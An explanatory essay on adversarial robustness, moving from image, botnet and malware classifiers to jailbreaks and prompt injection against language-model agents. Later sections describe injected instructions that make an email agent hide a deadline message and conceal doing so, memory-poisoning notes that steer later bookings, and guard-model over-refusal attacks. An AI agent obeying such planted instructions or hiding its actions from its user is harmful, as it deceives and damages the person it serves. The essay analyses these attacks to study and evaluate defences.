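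## Does a defence built for one kind of attack stop another?

Like the malware detectors with 40 features, defences for image classifiers depend on what their designers assumed about the attacker. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested the defence that performed best under the standard rules against an attacker who ignored them.

### Handwritten digits with altered backgrounds

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, to withstand l∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether it would also withstand content-preserving perturbations, which on this dataset means any change that leaves the digit clearly readable.

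The attack changed only the background around the digit. The foreground included every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The attack could change the remaining pixels by any amount, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle and repeated this until the network misclassified the digit. It required no knowledge of the network or its training data, and the median number of queries before an error was six. If every line had the same chance of causing an error, that chance would be about 11%. A test with only one line per digit could then have shown a respectable accuracy of about 89%. Some of the errors may have been reasonable readings, since a line can make a 1 look like a 7.

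As with the photograph shifted by one pixel, raising the l∞ budget would not have solved the problem, because a budget large enough to include the altered digits would also include pictures of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues thought further progress under the standard rules was unlikely to stop the background attack. Researchers have since tried training on a wider range of attacks and measuring the size of a change in other ways.

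### Training against several norms

Even a defence against small changes in one norm may fail against small changes in another, because the budgets usually overlap only in part. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 stays within the usual l∞ budget, but the change's l2 norm is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l∞ budget. Partly for this reason, Kamal and colleagues tried six kinds of change on their ballots, after the earlier ballot study had used only the l∞ norm.

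An obvious response is adversarial training (training the model on attacked pictures) with attacks in all three of the l1, l2 and l∞ norms. Researchers then measure union accuracy, the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack. *S2O* (2026) notes that this can never be higher than the lowest accuracy for a single norm. It can be much lower. A model with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 60% under the three attacks has a union accuracy of 60% if its failures overlap as much as possible, but only 15% if they don't overlap at all.

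Recent results are still modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100 it reaches 39.65%, compared with 37.52% for the better of the earlier methods. An attacker who can choose among the three norms therefore gets a wrong label for about 60% of the ImageNet-100 pictures, although the model misclassifies 26% of them without any attack.

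*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell when the attacks covered all three norms, though more training data helped. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several attempts to defend one model against diverse attacks and concludes that the gains "remain limited". New training objectives improve only marginally on ordinary adversarial training, while larger models and combinations of models require too much computation to be practical.

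### Attacks the model has not met

In multi-norm tests, the model has usually trained on the same kinds of attack it later faces. Gilmer and colleagues recommended a harder test, in which the developer trains on some families of content-preserving changes and holds back others for evaluation. They considered this more reliable than searching for the worst change within a small budget, but did not expect it to show how well a model would perform against an intelligent attacker.

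*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 1,440 configurations, adapting 40 pretrained networks to six datasets with two training objectives and three training procedures. Training used only l∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. The tests used four attacks in each of the three norms and 11 common faults such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, so 19 of the 23 kinds of change did not appear in training. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of newer designs. The choice of network can therefore affect how well a defence transfers, even when the training attack stays the same.

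These tests apply snow and blur at settings that were not chosen to fool a particular network. An attacker could try many settings and submit the one that worked, as with the lines on the digits. So a good average score on common faults does not show that a model would withstand someone who used the same faults deliberately.

Results also look much worse when the attacker can choose the most effective attack. MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) covers 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the models did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks. On CIFAR-10, always answering "cat" is right 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. However, the finding depends on the benchmark's strongest settings, because no model can recognise a picture that an attack has almost erased.

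An average score across the attacks can improve while the worst case stays the same. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark to test a training method that keeps adjusting which attacks it trains on. It reports a better average score than earlier methods for one network design and comparable scores for others, often with much less computation. A better average helps a developer who expects a mixture of attacks, but an attacker who knows the model's weakest point will use only the attack that exploits it.

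### Measuring a change by where it leads

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues changed a photograph of a rose hip in several ways, each with an l∞ norm of 240/255. People could still see the fruit when the change added noise, blur or stronger colours, but another change of the same size turned the picture into something else. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy under an lp budget may be neither achievable nor desirable.

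Their alternative, Projected Displacement, measures how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. For a picture x, the method takes training pictures from every other class and finds the direction u that leads from x to each of them. The size of a change δ is then

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the picture in direction u, and g(x, u) is half the distance from x to the training picture in that direction. A change of size 1 therefore goes halfway to a picture of another class.

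Suppose a picture has two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), and the only training picture from another class is (0.9, 0.5). The only relevant direction is brightening the first pixel, and g is half the 0.4 difference between the first pixels, or 0.2.

| Change | l2 and l∞ norm | Projected Displacement | Within a budget of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the first pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | No |
| Darken the first pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
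| Brighten the second pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |

The same change could have a different size if it started from another picture, because other classes would lie in other directions.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of common fault at five levels of severity. They could set a budget that allowed most of the faults but excluded changes that replaced the picture with one from another class, which no l∞ budget could do. DreamSim, a measure that uses neural networks tuned to human judgements of similarity, separated the faults from the replacements about as well. But attackers can fool such networks too, so they may find a change that looks large to people but has a small DreamSim score.

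Projected Displacement depends on the training pictures, though not on a neural network. In the toy example, the attacker may change the second pixel by any amount, because no picture from another class lies in that direction. If such pictures exist but the developer didn't collect any, the measure will allow changes that alter the content. Both measures also need an original picture to start from, so they suit the harasser with a particular photograph better than the troll who can upload any objectionable image. They only specify the attack, so the developer still has to build a classifier that withstands it.

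### Training on cheap attacks to stop realistic ones

Realistic attacks are often too slow to generate in the numbers that training requires. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether faster, unrealistic attacks could replace them. They trained models for text, network traffic and Windows malware on either unrealistic or realistic attacks, then tested each model against a realistic attack. The table gives robust accuracy in that test.

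| Task | Realistic attack | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
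| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

The unrealistic text attack, DeepWordBug, changes individual characters, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with similar ones and might produce "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug texts but only 7.3% of the TextFooler ones. Training on DeepWordBug gave some protection against TextFooler, but much less than training on TextFooler itself. It still gave less when the training ran four times as long.

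Training on TextFooler also helped against PWWS, another attack that replaces words. It raised robust accuracy on film reviews from 12.2% to 27.5%, while training on DeepWordBug raised it to 19.6%. However, these attacks are less "realistic" than that term suggests. In the reader study described earlier, by some of the same researchers, people suspected 60% of the texts altered by word-replacing attacks.

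**Botnets.** Here the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, the standard method for images. It did not enforce any of the dependencies between network traffic features, as FENCE does, and none of its examples satisfied them. Training on these examples still stopped FENCE completely, and it reduced ordinary detection less than training on FENCE examples did. For the Virut botnet, AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training on the unrealistic examples and to 71.9% after training on FENCE examples.

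Both attacks relied most heavily on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and training on either attack corrected the detector's treatment of it. An attack that used other features might still succeed. This part of the study also did not test changes to live traffic, because FENCE alters feature values within known rules.

**Malware.** AIMED alters real Windows programs and runs them in a simulated computer to check that they still work. Training on examples from three attacks that altered only feature values gave almost no protection against AIMED, even though one of the three respected known limits on the features. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Had this training worked, it would have saved time, since projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED took about 45 seconds.

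Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing how the attacks moved their examples. They measured the cosine of the angle between the realistic and unrealistic changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware. AIMED also moved programs much further on average than the unrealistic attacks did. A few extreme programs may account for much of that average, because a very large standard deviation of 629, which the table lists under another attack, seems to belong to AIMED.

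They advise trying a small number of unrealistic examples first, and say that if these bring no improvement, no larger number will. That goes further than their experiments, which increased the number at most fourfold. But the malware result agrees with the later tests of AdvDA, in which training against changes to features did not protect the detector from changes to working programs.

### Submitting ordinary inputs until one fails

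Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and some attackers can exploit this. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because all of them made some errors on their test sets, and many made more errors than an undefended model.

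Suppose an undefended classifier labels 95% of ordinary inputs correctly and a defended one labels 88% correctly. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs at random needs 20 attempts on average to find an error in the undefended classifier, but only about eight in the defended one. With ten attempts, the chance of finding at least one error is 40% for the undefended classifier and 72% for the defended one.

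The attack of submitting ordinary inputs until one gets through is useful for checking whether a threat model makes sense. If an attacker could achieve his goal this way, he has little reason to modify the input he was given. The troll with a folder of forbidden pictures can try another picture when the filter blocks one, so the filter's ordinary error rate matters a great deal. The man streaming tonight's boxing match can't use this attack because he needs to get that particular video past the filter. A website can make the attack harder by banning an account after its first forbidden upload.

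### When a stronger attacker appears to do worse

Hardness inversion points to a weak attack in the test, even if the threat model is reasonable. Readers can sometimes detect it from the budgets alone. *S2O* reports tests on CIFAR-10 that include budgets of 2/255 in the l∞ norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 2/255 gives a change with an l2 norm of about 0.43, so the l2 attacker can do everything the l∞ attacker can. If a paper reported 70% robust accuracy under this l2 budget and 65% under this l∞ budget, its l2 attack would have missed some errors. A second set of tests uses budgets of 8/255 in the l∞ norm and 1.5 in the l2 norm. The largest l∞ change then has an l2 norm of 1.74, so neither attacker can do everything the other can, and either score could be higher without any mistake in the test.

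One common cause is gradient masking, where the model still makes errors, but its gradients don't lead the attack to them. The ballot classifier whose gradient the computer rounded to zero is an extreme case. Talluri reports that researchers have also found gradient masking, under certain settings, in models trained with TRADES, a well-established adversarial training method. A black-box attack that doesn't use gradients can reveal the problem by finding errors that the white-box attack missed.

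### How many attacks justify a defence?

Even if the reported robust accuracy is correct, a developer has to decide whether it is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy. Suppose the undefended classifier labels 95% of ordinary inputs and 5% of attacked inputs correctly, while the defended one scores 88% and 50%. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, their overall accuracies in per cent are

95(1 − p) + 5p and 88(1 − p) + 50p.

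The defended classifier is better when 45p is greater than 7(1 − p), which means that p must exceed

p* = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained) = 7 / (7 + 45) = 7/52,

or about 13%.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that shows this comparison for three real models. One defended model was better than the undefended one if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. The other defended model was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than the first on ordinary inputs and more robust than the undefended model. In the example above, a third classifier with 91% ordinary accuracy and 20% robust accuracy would also never be the best choice. It beats the undefended classifier only when attacks exceed 21% of inputs, and at those rates the defended classifier beats both.

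The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. Its p*, the share of attacked pictures at which it is as accurate overall as the alternative, is about 7%. This assumes that the alternative is the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5% on unaltered pictures, and that it gets every attacked picture wrong.

The threshold can change greatly with the assumptions.

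| Assumption | p* |
|---|---|
| The original example | 13% |
| A better attack reduces the defended classifier's robust accuracy to 20% | 32% |
| Half the attackers ignore the budget and reduce both classifiers to 5% | 24% |
| An error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error | 1.5% |
| An ordinary error costs ten times as much as an error on an attack | 61% |

The last row may apply to a spam filter, because blocking an important email usually does more harm than letting through an advertisement. Against the test-set attacker, the defended classifier does worse on both attacks and ordinary inputs, so the defence would not be justified whatever the share of attacks. That share can also change once the defence is in use, because attackers may give up or switch to a method that works.

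### How easily can the attacker find an error?

The 2018 paper includes a disagreement about how much ordinary errors matter for security. Its main text argues that if defenders do not know what an attacker can do, a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disputes this in his own subsection. He thinks the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. For security, he would rather know how easily an attacker can find the errors, whether they are repeatable, and whether other models share them.

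Two faulty locks, each with a million possible codes, show the difference. The first opens to one wrong code, 000000, and the second opens to 500 wrong codes scattered at random. A burglar who knows about the first lock's fault can open it immediately, but would need about 2,000 guesses on average to open the second, even though it has 500 times as many errors.

Goodfellow's example is the single-step gradient attack, which produces exactly one altered picture for a given picture and budget. That altered picture is a single point, with no volume in the space of all pictures, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and the attacker can calculate it. On this view, a defence that removes such errors may improve security even if it adds a few scattered errors elsewhere.

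The test-set attack limits this argument, because scattered errors are also easy to find if the attacker can make about eight attempts. Which errors are easier to find depends on the attacker. Someone who knows the model's parameters and has one attempt will prefer to use the gradient, while someone with no expertise and a folder of pictures will keep uploading them. Goodfellow accepts that the answer depends on how the model is actually used. He considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

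An earlier experiment by Gilmer and others on artificial data gives both sides some support. The networks misclassified fewer than one random input in 100 million, so a test-set attack would have been hopeless, but an attacker who searched deliberately could still find errors reliably. This supports Goodfellow's point that volume is a poor guide to how easily an attacker succeeds. However, the networks were already almost as robust in the l2 norm as their error rate allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust on that dataset was to reduce their ordinary errors further. Nobody had shown that the same limit applies to real photographs.

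In a footnote, Goodfellow says he values research on small lp changes as basic science because it can reveal fundamental techniques and shortcomings of neural networks, which may later matter for security. The paper as a whole accepts this reason for studying the standard rules, but holds that researchers should state it openly instead of claiming to protect a real system. Removing an error found by searching within an lp budget may improve the model even if no attacker would have used that error.

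Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally hoped that a solution to the simple lp problem would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the lp measure, and they did not seem to carry over. In later tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, they did carry over for botnet detectors, but not for malware detectors.

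## How do these categories apply to language models and agents?

Botnet and malware detectors, like image classifiers, choose from a short list of labels, so their errors are usually easy to identify. A large language model writes free text, and an agent built on one can also send emails, edit files or buy things by calling other software. Many outputs could count as errors, and somebody has to decide which ones do.

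Researchers distinguish two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to obtain an output that the model should refuse to give, such as help with a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Some authors did this by hiding text in their manuscripts. When the target is an agent, NIST also calls prompt injection agent hijacking.

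| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The model's user | Someone whose text the model reads |
| Goal | An answer the model should refuse | An action or answer the user does not want |
| Starting point | None | The user's task and the surrounding material, which the attacker usually cannot change |
| Observer | Usually none | The user, who would oppose the attack |
| Main constraint | The answer must be useful to the attacker | The user must not notice in time |

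### A constraint on the answer

A jailbreaker can type nearly anything. No person has to find the message convincing, so it can be a polite question, a long story or a string of nonsense. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, this is an unconstrained input. The attacker starts with a request that the model would refuse, but the final message doesn't have to stay close to that request, because nobody compares the two.

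Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why the old limits on inputs don't carry over to language models. The correct label for a picture depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Limiting the size of the change is a rough way to keep the correct label the same. But a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the user types, so there is no correct label to preserve and no reason to keep the input close to an original.

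The constraint therefore moves to the output. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write P for the harmful request, T for the attacker's rewriting of it and M for the model. The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

The judge compares the answer with the original request, not the rewritten one, so the jailbreaker can change the prompt in any way that still produces a useful answer. This is similar to the payload constraint on malware.

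Suppose an attacker wants a convincing phishing email. If the model writes an essay on the history of phishing, it hasn't refused, but he can't use the essay. If he pastes in a finished phishing email and the model repeats it, the output is harmful but gives him nothing new. An output's usefulness therefore depends on what the attacker already has. Rando and colleagues dismiss attacks of the second kind as trivial. They also point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, in which case no single answer would show that the attack had succeeded.

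Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. A developer can screen the prompt, add safety rules to the model's standing instructions, retrain the model, intervene while it generates the answer, or check the finished answer. Screening prompts is difficult because the attacker's action space is unconstrained. Checking answers has an advantage because they must remain useful to the attacker. But the attacker reads the answer himself and, like the viewers of the illegal boxing stream, may accept an odd format that the filter doesn't recognise.

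### When another model is the judge

Most studies use a language model to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested six such judges on 2,000 hand-labelled answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was harmful and relevant to the request. The most accurate judge matched their labels 92% of the time. It missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 4% of the failures as successes. Another judge missed 52% of the successes.

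Even the best judge can distort a comparison between attacks. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, this judge would report about 8% (0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.04). If another succeeds 60% of the time, it would report about 51%. The judge would therefore understate the difference between the two attacks.

Rando and colleagues also note that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. They add that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses.

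### Hiding an attack from the agent's user

An attacker who injects instructions has to consider the agent's user. Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether any messages are urgent. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The user could notice this attack in the marketing email or in the agent's summary. If he opens the email, its text must look genuine, which makes it a non-suspicious input. If he reads only the summary, the email can contain anything, but the summary must not reveal what the agent did. Gilmer and colleagues' five action spaces describe only what the attacker submits, so they don't cover whether the model's reply must look innocent.

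The example comes from a public contest that scored this kind of concealment, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on the final reply because an agent's action log is usually too long for a user to check. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used online tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page, could see the conversation so far, and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take.

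In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment. Every score had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the first check, so an attack could succeed in them without being concealed.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check, for concealment, in about 53% of those cases. When Claude took the harmful action, its reply passed only about 24% of the time. Without the second check, the contest would have reported about twice as many successes against Gemini and four times as many against Claude.

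Dziemian and colleagues are only partly right to describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. They reason that real attackers would know less about the agent's task, but each rate is an average over every attempt, including those by beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better.

Successful attacks also didn't always work when repeated on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same picture the same label, so an input either fools it or doesn't. But an input to an agent may work only some of the time, so a single test can miss a real weakness.

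### Effects that stay in an agent's memory

A language model does not normally remember earlier conversations. Some agents add a memory, a store of notes that the software includes in the model's input in later sessions. An injection in one session can cause the agent to save a note that does harm in a later one.

For example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains instructions to remember that the user prefers that hotel. The agent saves this as a note but compares the hotels accurately, so the user notices nothing. A month later, he asks for a room in the same city. The software adds the note to the model's input, and the agent books that hotel because it treats the note as the user's own preference. The companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons were trying to plant notes like this.

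By the time of the booking, the agent may no longer be reading anything the attacker controls, so a filter on web pages can stop the attack only during the first session. Suppose 1,000 agents read the page, 2% save the note, and each affected user makes five bookings before anyone deletes the note. The attack could then influence 100 bookings. An attack that worked at the same rate, but only in the session where the agent read the page, would influence 20.

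The contest could not measure such effects because each scenario ended after one turn. These effects are also easier to conceal, since the user may see two normal conversations and never see the note that connects them. A product could show users every new note and the page it came from, so that they could object.

### Limiting how improbable the text may be

Jailbreaks are hard to compare because attackers have so much freedom that one may produce readable prose and another gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues therefore propose limiting how improbable the text may be, based on how often its words appear next to each other in a very large collection of writing. This limit serves roughly the same purpose as the lp budget for images.

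Their unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. If a appears C(a) times in the collection and b follows it C(a, b) times, the probability of b after a is

P(b after a) = C(a, b) / C(a).

They add one to the count for each pair so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. A run of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

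If all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If four of them have a probability of 1 in a million instead, the perplexity is about 19,000, and with five it is about 72,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, so the run with four rare pairs would pass and the run with five would fail.

They tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The two attacks that produced gibberish almost never got past the limit in their original form. The researchers then adapted all five attacks to the limit. The strongest, one of the two gibberish attacks, succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the limit. The three attacks designed to produce readable text succeeded 10% to 19% of the time. Testing only the original attacks would have suggested that the limit stopped the most dangerous one.

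A tighter limit, which let through only 95% of ordinary text, helped more. The strongest attack struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time against Llama2-7b, an older model. But such a filter would reject one ordinary message in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

The filter also works unevenly across languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, the original limit rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29% of the German ones and 68.7% of the Finnish ones. They consider this good generalisation for an English collection, but most German speakers would find a 29% rejection rate too high. The limit rejected none of the Chinese versions, so it may hardly restrict an attacker who writes in Chinese.

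Perplexity doesn't measure what people find suspicious any better than an lp norm measures what they see. This matters less for jailbreaks because they usually have no human observer. A limit on perplexity does constrain the attacker if the company running the model rejects improbable messages.

### Counting attempts, computation and money

A threat model can also limit the attacker's resources. Boreiko and colleagues count the calculations an attack requires, so that attacks run on different computers can be compared. They compared their filter with one that uses the target model to judge how probable a text is. The strongest attack succeeded 62% of the time against both, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. Boreiko and colleagues say the second filter gives a false sense of security. That is true against an attacker with plenty of computing power, but an attacker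 with a fixed amount might have to give up.

An attacker's budget is easier to interpret when it is measured in money rather than calculations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

Recent prompt injection tests often allow attackers a fixed number of attempts. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some test cases resisted almost every attempt while others were much easier. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded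 only 2.0% of the time.

By December 2026, attack success rates varied widely across models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. The figures come from Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the injection contest. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, although it also tests models privately for AI developers.

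Fifteen attempts may be too few to represent a determined attacker. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a method for training agents to resist injections. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers chose as especially vulnerable.

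The same researchers found that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. One automated tool found 7,132 working injections and another found 4,282. Under the worst of three new attacks, a model failed on 19 of the 40 vulnerable tasks after training on the larger collection and on 11 after training on the smaller one. The same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the tools tended to reuse the same trick in different words, so thousands of examples covered only a small part of the action space.

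Some attackers can also hold a conversation, so their input is a sequence of messages, and they can choose each one after seeing the model's reply to the last. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models. The title calls the attacks prompt injections, but tactics such as rephrasing a refused request are jailbreaks in the sense used here. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single-message attacks (2.7% succeeded, compared with 3.6%) but worse against attacks spread over a conversation (24.7% compared with 16.2%).

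Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded 64.9% of the time with single messages but only 30.9% of the time with conversations. This looks like hardness inversion, because an attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first. The conversations probably left out some of the single messages that worked, so 30.9% probably understates how often a conversational attacker could succeed.

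### When the goal is a refusal

Some attackers want a model to refuse too much. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, for example, an attacker alters pictures so that a guard model blocks harmless requests. This attacks availability without changing the training data, a combination that Barreno and colleagues had found to be rare.

If x is a harmless picture, δ the change and G the guard model, the attacker needs

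G(x + δ, t) = unsafe for every realistic request t, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker can't choose t, because the victims write their own requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* assumes that he knows the guard model's parameters, which is reasonable for models that anyone can download. The attack succeeded between 78% and 84% of the time against four guard models.

The paper requires the change to be imperceptible so that people don't notice the tampering and keep sharing the pictures. But the attacker chooses the pictures, and someone who downloads a landscape has no original to compare it with. The picture only has to look genuine, so the action space is non-suspicious input. The attack succeeds even within a tight limit, but a guard model trained to withstand changes within that limit might still block a landscape with visibly altered colours. The attacker could also look for unaltered pictures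 that the guard model blocks by mistake.

Other attacks with the same goal don't need to be subtle. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Tracebit planted text in decoy credentials to make an intruder's AI agent refuse to continue. Agents built on five different models achieved at least one of their objectives in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. Here the network's owner supplies the adversarial input, and the intruder's agent is the target. The text doesn't have to look normal, although an intruder who was watching might tell the agent to ignore it. Tracebit had not yet tested models whose safety training had been removed.

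A defence against injection can accidentally cause a similar failure. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document that it flags. In one of the PIPETTE tests, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time with PromptGuard. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would succeed whenever PromptGuard detected the attack, because the agent would lose the whole email or document.

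Evaluations can account for this by checking whether the agent still completes the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked agents protected by five defences. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A user also has less reason to suspect an attack when the agent does what he asked. The paper's main results, however, count every attack that achieved the attacker's task, even if the user's task failed, so they measure a less demanding goal.

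### Are the problems too vague to measure?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models may produce another decade of little progress. Small changes to images were a clearly defined problem, and researchers still haven't solved it. They say the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

"Harmful" has no formal definition, and some threat models let the attacker retrain the model. Searching for attacks is difficult because text consists of separate tokens, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts the way he can adjust a pixel's brightness. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Rando and colleagues accept that prompt injection often has a clearer goal, since a program can check whether an agent sent an email, but they see no meaningful limit on what the attacker may write.

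Rando and colleagues also consider several replies, including that the work has become harder because researchers have turned from toy problems to real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. They see value in demonstrating real weaknesses, even when nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend smaller, formally defined problems, and they want each paper to state which of these two purposes it has. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* similarly calls for measurable sub-problems and shared leaderboards. Boreiko and colleagues' limit on improbable text is one such problem, although solving it would not protect a model from ordinary-looking prompts.

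A second reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images, because some outputs are wrong in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that it is hard even to check that a model never expresses dangerous knowledge, because it can express the same knowledge in many ways.

A third reply is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true on average, but think protection against the worst case has barely improved. The tests with 15 and 250 attempts support this distinction, since a model can resist nearly all ready-made attacks and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

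Later work weakens one part of their argument, the claim that human experts often find better attacks than automated methods. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. On a replica of the injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios. Human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

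OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it was trained against the same attacker. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse, so outside researchers can't repeat the test.

Xu and colleagues criticise evaluations that report only a success rate. They tested 13 attacks and five defences with a wider set of measures, including how consistently an attack works and whether it transfers to other models. The results often contradicted conclusions based on the success rate alone. They also found that studies of defences were far fewer and less varied than studies of attacks, partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

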